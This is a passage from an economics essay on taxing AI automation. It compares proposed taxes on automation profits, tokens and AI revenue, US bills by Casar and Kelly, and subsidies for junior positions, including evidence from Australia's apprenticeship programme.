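| 2 | $10,500 | 53% | $2,800 | $10,500 |
| 7 | $3,000 | 65% | $1,000 | $18,000 |
| Very many | Almost none | 70% | Almost none | $21,000 |

Competition therefore doubles automation and eliminates the profit from it. A firm that alone chose not to automate would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, so it automates even if it foresees the result. More productive AI worsens the problem in the model, because each firm also expects to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when all of them automate.

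Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject several other remedies because these don't change what a firm gains from one more layoff. A universal basic income gives people the same money to spend whether or not the firm lays anyone off. An ordinary profits tax takes the same share of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable number of layoffs stays the same. The automation-profits tax described earlier avoids this problem because it doesn't tax the profit from work that people do.

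Sharing profits with workers would return some money to customers, but workers would spend only half of it on the industry's products. If the seven firms gave their workers all their profits, they would still automate 61% of jobs, compared with 65% without profit sharing. Firms could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and its rivals could not easily see how much it had automated.

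Retraining works better because it reduces the income that laid-off workers lose. If they soon earned as much as before, the right tax would be zero. If they ended up earning more, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining, so the tax could shrink over time.

The argument has a serious weakness. In the basic model, the industry produces and sells as much after the layoffs as before, but at lower prices. If spending falls by 10%, so do prices, and anyone whose income has not changed can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain because they add up wages and profits in dollars. They acknowledge the problem when they discuss more productive AI, where they say that their measure understates what people can consume. They also depart from Diamond and Mirrlees by letting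 owners keep untaxed profits, and in the basic model owners spend none of these profits on the industry's products. In practice, owners would spend or invest the money somewhere, and other industries would gain sales.

If prices did not fall quickly, widespread layoffs could cause a recession, but a central bank can cut interest rates much faster than a legislature can design a tax on automation. The argument also applies poorly to law, because junior lawyers buy hardly any of the contract reviews their firms sell. That puts λ close to zero, which would make the tax close to zero.

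### A tax code that favours machines

A government that taxes labour too heavily may need an automation tax to offset the effect. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that US taxes took about 25.5% of what employers spent on labour in the 2010s. The effective tax on the return from equipment and software was about 20% in 2000 and 10% in the 2010s, and fell to about 5% after a 2017 tax reform.

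This gap can lead firms to automate work that people would do at a lower real cost. For example, a junior's work on a contract might cost a firm $100, including about $25 in tax, and she might be willing to do it for the remaining $75. Software at $90 would be cheaper for the firm. But the tax only moves money to the government, so almost $90 of resources would go into software to replace work she would have done for $75.

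More generous depreciation rules account for about half of the fall in the tax on equipment and software up to the 2010s. Depreciation rules determine how soon a firm can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit. Suppose a firm pays 21% tax on profits and buys $1 million of servers. If it deducts the whole cost immediately, it saves $210,000 in tax this year. If it deducts $100,000 a year for ten years, it saves the same total, but at 5% interest those savings are worth about $170,000 today.

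The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment and software immediately from 2018 to 2022. The share they could deduct immediately then fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40% at the start of 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January of that year. It also restored the immediate deduction for developing software in the United States and left the main payroll tax rates unchanged. By Acemoglu and colleagues' method, the tax on equipment and software should therefore have risen for a few years and then returned to roughly 5%, about a fifth of the tax on labour.

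The Congressional Budget Office earlier estimated higher taxes on capital, partly because it left out immediate deductions that Congress might not renew. That reason no longer applies to the full deduction. However, depreciation rules make little difference to a law firm that rents its AI, since the firm can deduct subscription fees as it pays them, just as it deducts salaries. The companies that build data centres get the benefit and may or may not pass it on in lower prices.

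Acemoglu and colleagues agree with Diamond and Mirrlees that a government with well-set taxes on labour and capital does not need to tax automation. They put the best rates at about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by 4%. If the government can't change those taxes, they favour an automation tax of 10.15%. It would apply only to machines in tasks where people have a comparative advantage, so firms would automate such a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. The tax would raise employment by 1.1%, but it would raise welfare by the equivalent of only 0.09% of consumption.

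These figures depend on how much taxing capital reduces saving. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that savings fall by 0.65% for each 1% cut in the share of the return that savers keep. Many theoretical studies assume a far stronger response, which would make a high tax on capital more harmful. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, the think tank Tax Foundation also objects that the argument overlooks the useful work people can do after a machine replaces them at a supermarket checkout. This objection is fair for people who soon find similar jobs, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which workers who lose their jobs earn 5 to 25% less in the long run.

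The gap may also have widened mainly in America. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022) found in *Automation and Taxation* that tax rates on labour and capital had stayed roughly constant in most European countries over the previous decade, although they measured these rates differently.

Cutting high taxes on labour could help beginners, because these taxes take part of the return on training. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best tax on labour is even lower when people can choose how much skill to acquire. The effect on learning at work is probably smaller, because beginners pay for much of their training by accepting lower wages, and a tax on wages reduces the take-home pay they give up.

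### Replacing lost tax revenue

In 2017 Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to make up for the income tax lost when robots replace workers. Rebelo and colleagues reject this argument because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue.

The European evidence is less clear. Hötte and colleagues studied 19 countries from 1995 to 2016 and found that robots reduced tax revenue until 2007 but had no clear effect afterwards. Computers and communications technology had no clear effect on total revenue in either period. These results predate language models, and AI that replaced far more workers could have a larger effect. Even then, a government short of revenue could raise taxes that do not discourage automation. Adam N. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, warns that very high taxes on AI would drive its development abroad, which would also reduce the revenue.

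### What these taxes would do for beginners

A tax on automation can preserve some entry-level tasks whatever its purpose, but most of these rates are too low to preserve many. A 5% tax raises the price of $90 software to $94.50, so the law firm still automates reviews that would cost $100 if juniors did them. If AI can do a review for $10, even the 10.15% tax makes no difference. The tax per job that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose could be much higher, but it would protect senior jobs as much as junior ones.

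Governments should not add these rates together to justify a larger tax, because the rates apply to different things and each study covers only one problem. If a government lent money to displaced workers and cut payroll taxes, two of the arguments below would largely disappear, but beginners might still get too little practice.

| Argument | What the tax corrects | Size and duration | Does it help beginners learn? |
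|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who cannot retrain (Rebelo and colleagues) | Income tax that cannot treat occupations differently | 5.1% at first, zero after three decades | No, it steers young people towards other occupations |
| Low pay for cognitive workers (Growiec and colleagues) | The same limit on income tax | No rate or end date, and a subsidy while cognitive workers earn more | Unclear, because the model has no learning |
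| Workers who cannot borrow (Beraja and Zorzi) | Automation that comes too fast for displaced workers | 5 to 7%, roughly zero by year 25 | Perhaps for a time, but new generations lose slightly overall |
| Lost customers (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas) | Sales that a firm's layoffs cost its rivals | Up to the spending lost per job, until displaced workers regain their income | Only where the jobs it saves are junior ones |
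| Biased tax code (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Higher taxes on labour than on machines | 10.15%, for as long as the bias lasts | A little, though lower taxes on labour would do more |
| Lost revenue (Gates) | Income tax that workers no longer pay | No agreed rate, for as long as revenue falls short | No, unless government spends the money on training |

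## What could be taxed, and who would pay

Afrouzi and colleagues' tax applies to the profit a firm earns on each task that software does, but firms don't record profit by task. A law firm's accounts list fees, salaries, rent and software subscriptions, not what the firm earned from automated contract review. Governments have therefore turned to things they can measure, such as the tokens an AI company sells, though none of these shows whether a beginner lost the chance to learn.

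### Profit that no accounts record

Suppose a client pays a law firm $500,000 for advice on a merger. The partners' time costs $290,000 and the software that reviews the contracts costs $10,000, so the firm makes a profit of $200,000. If juniors had done the review, it would have cost $100,000.

How much of that profit came from automation depends on the accountant's method. Dividing the profit in proportion to costs attributes about $6,700 to the automated review. Using the juniors' cost in place of the software's raises that to about $51,000, and counting everything the firm saved raises it to $90,000. At the 27.1% rate from the earlier example, the firm would owe about $1,800, $13,900 or $24,400 respectively. The firm would naturally choose the first method. To challenge that, the tax office would have to estimate what the review would have cost if juniors had done it.

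The estimate gets harder as people forget how firms used to work, and a firm that opens next year will have no earlier staff to compare against. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) ask what happens when a tax stops an established company from replacing its employees and a new competitor then sells the same service with machines. They also point out that a law firm may hire fewer associates and paralegals without laying anyone off. Congress could instead list the work that people ought to do and tax any firm that gives it to machines. That would treat old and new firms alike, but legislators would struggle to agree on what belongs on the list, and opinions would keep changing.

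Costs are also hard to divide, because a law firm usually buys one AI subscription for everybody. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profit from contract review and subsidise the cost of designing the service for small landlords, but one invoice covers the AI used for both.

If the tax and the subsidy have the same rate, the firm gains nothing by misreporting how it used the subscription. If it reports $1,000 of the cost as new work instead of old, it collects $271 more in subsidy. But it can no longer deduct that $1,000 from its automation profit, so its tax also rises by $271. A tax alone would lack this safeguard. With or without the subsidy, the firm could still credit its fees to the partners' judgement instead of the software.

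### Five things officials could measure

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out taxes on things as varied as data centres' water use and robotaxis. Five tax bases come up most often in the debate about jobs.

The oldest proposal is to tax machines. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, raised a difficulty with this in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), asking, "What counts as one robot?" A tax on the purchase price avoids the need to count, because two small robot arms would be taxed the same as one large one if they cost the same in total. Officials would still have to decide whether a warehouse conveyor is a robot, and a tax on machines would not cover software.

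Changing depreciation allowances would require no new definition, because tax offices already sort equipment into classes. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a system close to "economic depreciation", in which firms deduct a machine's cost over the years in which it wears out or earns income. Spending on machines would then get roughly the same tax treatment as wages, though the change would hardly affect firms that rent their AI.

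AI companies already count tokens, which are often just parts of words, to bill their customers. But each company divides text in its own way, so the same document can produce different counts in different models. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, adds that the count also depends on the language of the text. A tax on the number of tokens would therefore charge firms different amounts for the same work, and an AI company could lower the tax by making its tokens bigger. A tax on the value of tokens largely avoids these problems.

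AI revenue is easier to check because it appears on invoices, but it is hard to separate out when companies sell AI together with something else. An office-software company that adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription from $30 a month to $36 could report $6 of AI revenue, or none if it leaves the price at $30.

Excess profits are profits above a normal return on investment. If investors put $10 billion into an AI company and could have earned 8% elsewhere, the first $800 million of annual profit is a normal return and the rest is excess. A tax on excess profits may, for now, raise little from the companies people have in mind. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that supply the infrastructure or distribute AI earn a great deal.

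The table shows how each base would treat the law firm's two uses of the same rented software.

| Base | Existing record | Automated contract review | New service for landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Purchase invoices | Untaxed | Untaxed |
| Depreciation allowances | Tax returns | Affected only through the AI company's costs | The same |
| Tokens | AI companies' billing records | Taxed | Taxed at the same rate |
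| AI revenue | AI companies' invoices | Taxed | Taxed at the same rate |
| AI companies' excess profits | Company accounts | Affected only if the AI company earns excess profits | The same |
| Automation profits | None | Taxed | Untaxed, with a subsidy |

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. A token tax treats both uses alike, which hardly matters if the purpose is to raise revenue but matters a great deal if it is to keep beginners learning, because the new service may be where they learn next.

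### South Korea's smaller tax break

The measure most often called a robot tax is South Korea's cut to a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment that raises productivity, including automation. Before the cut, large firms could subtract 3% of the cost from their tax bill, medium-sized firms 5% and small firms 7%. A reform the government proposed in August 2017 lowered the credit to 1% for large firms and 3% for medium-sized firms from 2018, and left it at 7% for small firms.

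The "robot tax" reduced the government's tax credit for firms that automate but did not end it. For a large firm buying a $100,000 machine, the cost after the credit rose by about 2%, from $97,000 to $99,000. That increase is less than half of the 5.1% tax that is optimal for the first decade in Rebelo and colleagues' model. The credit also covered equipment that does not necessarily replace workers, such as systems for managing supplies.

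There is little evidence of the policy's effect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites one evaluation, which suggests that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. If so, even a small change in the price of machines can affect whether undecided firms buy them. But any comparison between firms that lost part of the credit and firms that kept it has to separate the effect of that loss from the effects of two other changes in 2018. The minimum wage rose by 16.4%, which hit small firms hardest, and the top rate of corporate tax rose from 22% to 25%, which affected only the largest firms. An increase in employment would also be weak evidence that beginners learned more.

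The policy did not last long either. In 2019, when investment was weak, the government proposed raising the credit again for a year. A tax meant to protect skills would have to last much longer, since beginners take years to become senior workers.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants an AI tax to pay for public jobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on 6 August 2026. The tax would apply to large AI companies, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

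The company would pay whichever is higher: initially, 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). That revenue includes certain transactions with affiliated companies, so a technology group could not easily avoid the tax by having one division supply AI to another.

An AI company that sells tokens worth $100 million for $100 million would owe $3 million, because the revenue calculation gives $3 million and the token calculation gives $2 million, and the company pays the higher figure. The token calculation gives the higher figure only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if the company gives many of them away. If it earned only $50 million from the same tokens, it would owe $2 million under the token calculation instead of $1.5 million under the revenue calculation.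 For a company that charges the market price, the bill is in effect a 3% tax on AI revenue. Casar said in an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post that the double calculation prevents companies from avoiding the tax by changing the definition of a token.

The tax rates depend on unemployment. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, says they stay at 2% and 3% while an unemployment measure called U-4 is no higher than 5%, and rise by formula above that. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. This design suits a tax that pays for public jobs, since it raises more money when more people need them, but it is less suited to protecting skills. The tax would rise in a recession caused by high interest rates, but would stay at its lowest rates if a generation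 of law graduates all found jobs managing shops.

Open-weight models need a separate rule because anyone can download and run them without buying tokens. According to Casar's announcement, a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This is the only part of the tax that tries to distinguish replacing workers from helping them, and it brings back all the problems of definition. A law firm that downloads a model and then hires ten juniors instead of thirty could say that its clients wanted less work done. The rule also treats similar firms differently, since the tax applies when a partner develops a new service with a rented model but not with a downloaded one.

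Under PRIA, up to 20% of the money each year could go to existing training programmes. But Casar told the interviewer that relying on job training during mass unemployment would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

According to the official record (U.S. Congress, 2026), the House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means. PRIA lists three cosponsors, all Democrats, and no roll-call vote.

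### Why a low token tax barely changes hiring

Suppose $6,000 of tokens can do the work of an employee who costs a firm $60,000 a year. If the AI company passes on all of a 2% tax, the firm pays $120 more and still saves $53,880 by replacing the worker. At Casar's 3% rate on revenue, it pays $180 more. The tax rate would have to be 900%, adding $54,000 to the $6,000 price, to make the software as expensive as the worker.

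A 2% tax changes the decision only where AI costs almost as much as the person. In this example, the tokens would have to cost between about $58,800 and $60,000. Some tasks probably fall in that range at any time, but few stay there for long if AI keeps getting cheaper.

The tax raises money because it applies to all AI use, including the great majority that replaces nobody. Each replaced job would bring in only $120 in tax, so it would take 500 of them to fund one new job at $60,000.

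A 900% tax on tokens would protect the worker, but it would make other uses too expensive. If the partner needs $6,000 of tokens to run the service for small landlords, they would cost her $60,000 with the tax. She would probably drop the idea, so beginners would keep their old work but lose the new work the service would have given them.

The automation-profits tax would not save this job either, because under the formula given earlier, with η at 4, the rate would have to be 99.9%. Afrouzi and colleagues' planner would want to save the job only if the learning it provides were worth at least 90% of the worker's cost.

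Falling prices make any token tax harder to set. If the tokens for this job fell from $6,000 to $600, a 2% tax would bring in $12 instead of $120. A fixed charge of $120 would keep revenue the same, but it would be 20% of the new price, and 200% after another tenfold fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, raises this objection to a fixed tax and says that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. Even if that overstates the fall for the models law firms use, a legislature could not revise a fixed charge often enough to keep up.

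Many economists would also exempt business uses of AI, which matter most for skill loss, because they dislike taxes on what firms use in production, for the reasons Diamond and Mirrlees gave. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want governments to distinguish final AI services from productive investment. An article excerpted on TaxProf Blog gives the example of taxing somebody who has ChatGPT write a love letter, but not somebody who uses it to build an advertising campaign. Irwin and colleagues would likewise exempt sales from one business to another. A token tax designed this way might raise revenue efficiently, but it would not apply to a law firm's contract review.

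Casar answers the efficiency argument by saying that AI use grows along with the unemployment it causes, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. That is a fair reason to fund a jobs programme with a token tax, but it does not make the tax any better at changing whom firms hire.

### Senator Kelly's three taxes

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would create three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI usage (measured by the data generated), and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The money would go into a fund for workers. The Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time.

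The bill uses a peculiar unit for the usage tax. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure the size of a file, and a machine can do a great deal of computation to produce a very small file.

A unit of ten kilobytes holds roughly 1,700 words of plain English. A 12,000-word legal memo would be about seven units, while a one-minute video of 60 megabytes would be 6,000. If a model read 3,000 contracts and replied in one sentence that a clause made the merger impossible, its reply would be far less than one unit. The tax would therefore fall much more heavily on people who make videos than on firms that replace junior lawyers, which would pay almost nothing.

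Kilobytes have the advantage of being a standard unit, which AI companies cannot redefine as they can tokens. But a company can compress a file, and the same contract takes up much more space as a scanned image than as text. The money a customer pays is also measured in standard units, and it is a better guide to what the AI was worth to her.

The excess-profits tax is closer to what economists usually recommend, but unlike an automation-profits tax, it falls on the company that sells AI. If the law firm doubles its profit by automating contract review, it owes nothing under this tax. The advertising tax is even less related to the problem, because a search engine earns the same from an advertisement whether or not the advertiser has replaced its junior staff.

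The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it. Like Casar's, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and Kelly would then have to reintroduce it. Taxes have one procedural advantage over most other AI legislation. Faivre and Cen explain that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, without the larger majority the Senate often needs to end debate.

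### Who pays when each use costs more

Casar and Kelly both want AI companies to pay, but the company that sends the money to the government can recover it by charging more. In a competitive market, the share of a small tax that ends up with buyers is

ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

where ε_S is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and ε_D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Whoever can adjust less easily pays more.

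If a 1% higher price leads AI companies to supply 3% more and customers to buy 1% less, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the $120 tax on $6,000 of tokens. The law firm pays $90 more for its tokens, and the AI company receives $30 less. If every data centre is already full, a 1% higher price might increase supply by only 0.5%. Buyers would then bear a third of the tax, or $40, and the AI company would bear $80. AI companies may therefore pay much of a new tax at first, but customers will bear more of it as the companies adjust how much they build.

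The law firm can also pass on its share, and a firm with some power over its prices may pass on more than the whole tax. The table compares a 10% tax on each use of the software with the 27.1% tax on automation profits, using the earlier example of a firm whose most profitable price is a third above its cost. It assumes that the software company passes on the full 10% and the law firm keeps using the software under either tax.

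| | No tax | 10% tax on each use | 27.1% tax on automation profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review, including tax on its use | $90 | $99 | $90 |
| Price to the client | $120 | $132 | $120 |
| Reviews sold | 4,572 | 3,123 | 4,572 |
| Revenue for the government | None | $28,000 | $37,000 |
| Firm's profit after tax | $137,000 | $103,000 | $100,000 |

The tax on use adds $9 to the cost of a review and $12 to its price, and clients buy almost a third fewer reviews. The profits tax raises more money. Clients pay the same price as before, and the owners bear the whole tax.

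Owners bear the whole of a profits tax only if it falls on pure profit, meaning what remains after every cost, including a normal return for investors. Ordinary corporate taxes come close to this when firms can deduct the whole cost of equipment at once. If the tax rate is 21%, the government in effect pays 21% of the cost of a machine and later takes 21% of what it earns, so an investment that was worth making before tax is still worth making. If firms must spread the deduction over ten years, the government's contribution is worth less, and some investments are no longer worth making. Ending immediate deductions for data centres, as some senators propose, would therefore make the profits tax more like a tax on machines. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that firms can end up with a subsidy if they deduct the full cost at once and also deduct the interest on money borrowed to cover it.

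A tax on AI could help some workers and hurt others. Junior lawyers whose work AI could do may gain if the tax makes AI more expensive. A paralegal who handles twice as many cases with AI as without it may lose, because her work would become less valuable. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to such taxes partly because AI sometimes replaces people and sometimes helps them, in ways that keep changing. A tax on every use would apply in both cases, so it could help or harm workers overall.

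### How far business taxes fall on owners, workers and customers

No country has taxed AI long enough for anyone to measure who paid. The closest evidence comes from ordinary taxes on company profits, which in practice fall partly on pure profit and partly on investment.

Owners seem to bear much less than the full burden of corporate taxes. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, estimated that when American states changed their corporate taxes, about 40% of the burden or benefit went to owners of firms, 30 to 35% to workers and 25 to 30% to landowners. Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020), in *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, studied retail prices and estimated the shares at about 31% for shareholders, 38% for workers and 31% for customers. The estimates differ partly because they divide the total among different groups. The first leaves out customers,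 so any share they bear is counted under the other groups.

Which workers bear the tax matters more for beginners, and the evidence on this conflicts. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018), in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, used 6,800 changes in German municipal business taxes and found that workers bore about half of the burden, with young and low-skilled workers bearing a larger share. Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax*, studied the American tax cut of 2017 and found that pay rose only for the best-paid tenth of employees within each firm. If a tax increase had the opposite effect of that cut, beginners would lose little in America but a good deal in Germany. The results could differ because German firms often bargain with unions over pay, or because tax increases are being compared with a cut.

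These percentages do not carry over directly to an automation-profits tax. When a firm invests less because of an ordinary profits tax, its workers have less equipment and usually earn less. A firm that responds to an automation-profits tax keeps some tasks for juniors, whose pay may rise. But if a government gives up on measuring automation profits and raises its general profits tax instead, firms lose that reason to keep tasks for juniors, and the German results suggest that the beginners the policy was meant to help could pay for it.

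### Under-reporting, foreign suppliers and downloaded models

A tax on tokens depends on records that the taxpayer keeps. An AI company could report a million tokens to its customer and half a million to the government for the same job. It could also supply a cheaper model than the one it charges for. Some models write long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees, which makes the true count hard to check from outside.

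Irwin and colleagues propose checks in three stages. The data centre's operator would first compare the reported tokens with its own records. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. They admit that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, so governments would need the third, which companies will resist to protect trade secrets. A tax on revenue needs much less checking, because customers' accounts show what they paid, and customers have a strong incentive to report the full amount as a cost.

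The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on American AI companies would amount to a subsidy for foreign ones, because American businesses would buy from abroad to avoid it. That is right if the tax depends on where the AI company is, but Irwin and colleagues would base it on where the customer is. A law firm in Texas would then owe the same tax on tokens from a company in Paris as on tokens from one in San Francisco. The European Union already collects value-added tax on digital services this way, even when the seller is on another continent, and business customers usually declare the tax themselves.

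This doesn't work for a model that the law firm downloads and runs on its own computers, because there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced AI chips, which could show who has the equipment to run large models. The register wouldn't cover models small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, and it wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

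Firms have more reason to avoid the tax when the rate is higher. At 3%, the law firm would save $180 for each $6,000 of tokens it replaced with its own model, which would rarely cover the extra cost of running and securing servers. At 900%, it would save $54,000, and nearly every firm would find a way to avoid the tax. Avoidance is therefore a much stronger objection to a tax high enough to change hiring than to a low one that raises revenue.

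AI companies can move their profits abroad more easily than they can move their customers. They can transfer software and patents to an affiliate in a low-tax country, which then charges the parent company for using them. An excess-profits tax would give them more reason to do this. Wamhoff and colleagues favour an additional tax on American companies' offshore profits when foreign governments tax those profits too lightly. Bastani and Waldenström note that if AI makes capital and labour more mobile, countries may have to coordinate their taxes.

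### Slower innovation and competition from abroad

Critics also object that taxing AI slows its development. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American states, says that taxes aimed specifically at AI discourage innovation and make local industries less competitive. It also calls on Congress to prohibit such taxes at the federal level. Irwin and colleagues support a token tax but accept that there is evidence for this concern, citing research showing that high taxes reduce the number of patents and lead inventors to move.

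A low tax on use would probably have little effect on adoption. If the price of an AI service halves every year, a 3% tax returns the price to its level about 16 days earlier. Even a 900% tax would delay the fall in price by only about three years and four months, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect entry-level tasks this way.

The effect on investment could be greater, because a tax on revenue applies even to companies that make no profit. An AI company with $10 billion of revenue and $11 billion of costs would owe $300 million under a 3% tax. If its profit were 5% of revenue, the tax would take 60% of that profit, unless the company could pass it on. Irwin and colleagues suggest exempting smaller companies and phasing the tax in only when AI profits become very large. This would protect young firms, but the tax would be lowest in the years when firms are deciding whether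 to keep their juniors.

A tax on excess profits should in theory not discourage investment, since investors still receive their normal return. In practice, they also need their successes to make up for their failures. If nine out of ten AI start-ups lose everything and the tenth makes a fortune, the prospect of that fortune is part of the reason people invested in all ten. A government that taxes the winner without refunding part of the losses makes investing in such start-ups less attractive.

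International competition affects companies that build AI differently from companies that use it. For builders, the main worry is that they will put their data centres abroad. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports the Tax Foundation's objection that two Senate proposals to end immediate deductions for data centres might drive investment overseas, because they would not apply outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute gives a similar warning about blocking data centres, but he would end their subsidies because he expects companies to build them anyway. A token tax charged where customers live avoids this problem, since moving a data centre does not change the tax owed.

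Other governments may retaliate. When European countries taxed the digital services of mostly American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could resist such pressure, and note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A small country acting alone would be less likely to succeed. The United States would face less risk of retaliation, because it would mostly be taxing American firms' sales to American customers.

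A high token tax could lead clients of firms that use AI to buy from abroad. A 2% tax would hardly affect the price of a contract review, but if a 900% tax raised it from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, clients could send their contracts to a firm in a country without the tax. A government can tax imported tokens because they are sold as tokens, but a contract review from London is sold as a legal service, and neither the client nor the tax office can see how much AI went into it. The home firm would lose the work and its juniors would lose the practice, while the government would collect no token tax on the review.

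## Paying firms to keep junior positions, and who would gain

A token tax of 2 or 3% barely changes whom firms hire, but a government could use the revenue to pay firms for keeping juniors. Such a subsidy acts directly on the decision to hire, and officials can run it from payroll records without estimating automation profits. But those records don't show whether a junior is learning, or whether the firm would have employed her anyway.

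### Four kinds of payment

Governments can subsidise junior positions in at least four ways.

| Subsidy | What the firm has to do | How it could collect without teaching anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy for all juniors | Employ people who are young or new to the occupation | Claim for the juniors it already has, whatever they do all day |
| Credit for new hires | Hire somebody | Replace its juniors every year and claim again |
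| Apprenticeship payment | Sign a training contract | Relabel existing staff as apprentices and skip the training |
| Retention credit | Show that the worker still has a job after a set time | Claim for people who would have stayed in work anyway |

Only the apprenticeship payment requires a firm to promise teaching. The other three depend on juniors learning through their work, but a firm can collect the money while using software to handle the contracts and having the junior format the results.

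### What an additional position costs

An additional position is a subsidised job that would not have existed without the subsidy. Suppose a law firm has 30 juniors and plans to keep only 20 because of AI. The government offers $10,000 a year for each junior, and the firm keeps 25. It collects $250,000 a year, but only five of the positions are additional, so each of those five costs the government $50,000 a year.

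Some juniors also leave before they have learned the job. The cost of one additional trained person is

s / (a × c)

where s is the subsidy per position, a is the share of positions that are additional and c is the share of juniors who finish their training. With a subsidy of $10,000 and one position in five additional, the cost is $50,000 if everyone finishes and $100,000 if half do. A subsidy that runs for three years costs up to three times as much.

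Most of that $50,000 is a transfer, since the firm receives $40,000 of it for four juniors it would have employed anyway. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents by discouraging work and investment, raising $50,000 costs it $15,000. The firm also keeps a fifth junior whose work is worth less to it than she costs, but the gap can't exceed the $10,000 subsidy for her, or it would still have let her go. The total cost to the economy is therefore at most $25,000 a year. That may be worth paying if she becomes a lawyer whom other firms will need, but perhaps not if she spends the year formatting documents.

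### Australia's apprenticeship subsidy

The best recent evidence on these numbers comes from Australia. In October 2020 its government began paying employers half of a new apprentice's wages for the first year, up to A$28,000. It later added 10% of wages in the second year and 5% in the third. Until June 2022, employers could sign up apprentices in almost any occupation, from plumbing to office management.

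Bowers, Rehill and Slaven (2026), in *A Rapid Evaluation of Australia's COVID-Era Apprentice Wage Subsidy Programs*, estimated how many apprenticeships would have begun without the subsidy. The whole country got it at once, so they had no comparison group. They used pre-pandemic records to work out how apprenticeship starts usually respond to unemployment, vacancies and business confidence, and predicted about 275,000 starts. The actual number was about 466,000, so the subsidy seems to have added 191,000, an increase of 70%.

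The prediction fitted the months just before the subsidy well, and the increase was much the same in Western Australia, which escaped most of the lockdowns. The prediction could still be wrong, since the pandemic was unlike anything in the earlier records. A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold when firms have less use for beginners. Australian employers were short of workers for much of the period, which may have made them more eager to take the subsidy.

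The government had planned to spend A$1.2 billion on 100,000 apprenticeships, according to SBS News' *Budget promise of apprentice subsidy welcomed by businesses*. That is A$12,000 per additional apprenticeship if all of them were additional. The government then removed the limit on numbers, and by March 2024 spending had passed A$7.5 billion, or about A$16,000 for each apprenticeship that began under the scheme. About 41% of these were additional, so each additional one cost about A$39,000. The Australian Treasury's official evaluation (2025) rounds this to A$40,000, with a range of A$30,000 to A$50,000.

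Each additional completed apprenticeship cost about A$80,000. This figure is less certain because most apprentices had not had time to finish, so the Treasury projected completions from the number who had cancelled within 18 months.

Two in five is a high share of additional positions compared with the one in five in the law firm example. The subsidy was also very large, and the difference between skilled trades and other occupations suggests that many employers who responded to it offered little training.

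| | Trades (such as carpentry) | Other occupations (such as office work) |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships begun | 199,000 | 267,000 |
| Additional apprenticeships | 77,000 | 114,000 |
| Increase over the prediction | 63% | 75% |
| Change in the share cancelled within 18 months | Down 0.7 points | Up 7 points |

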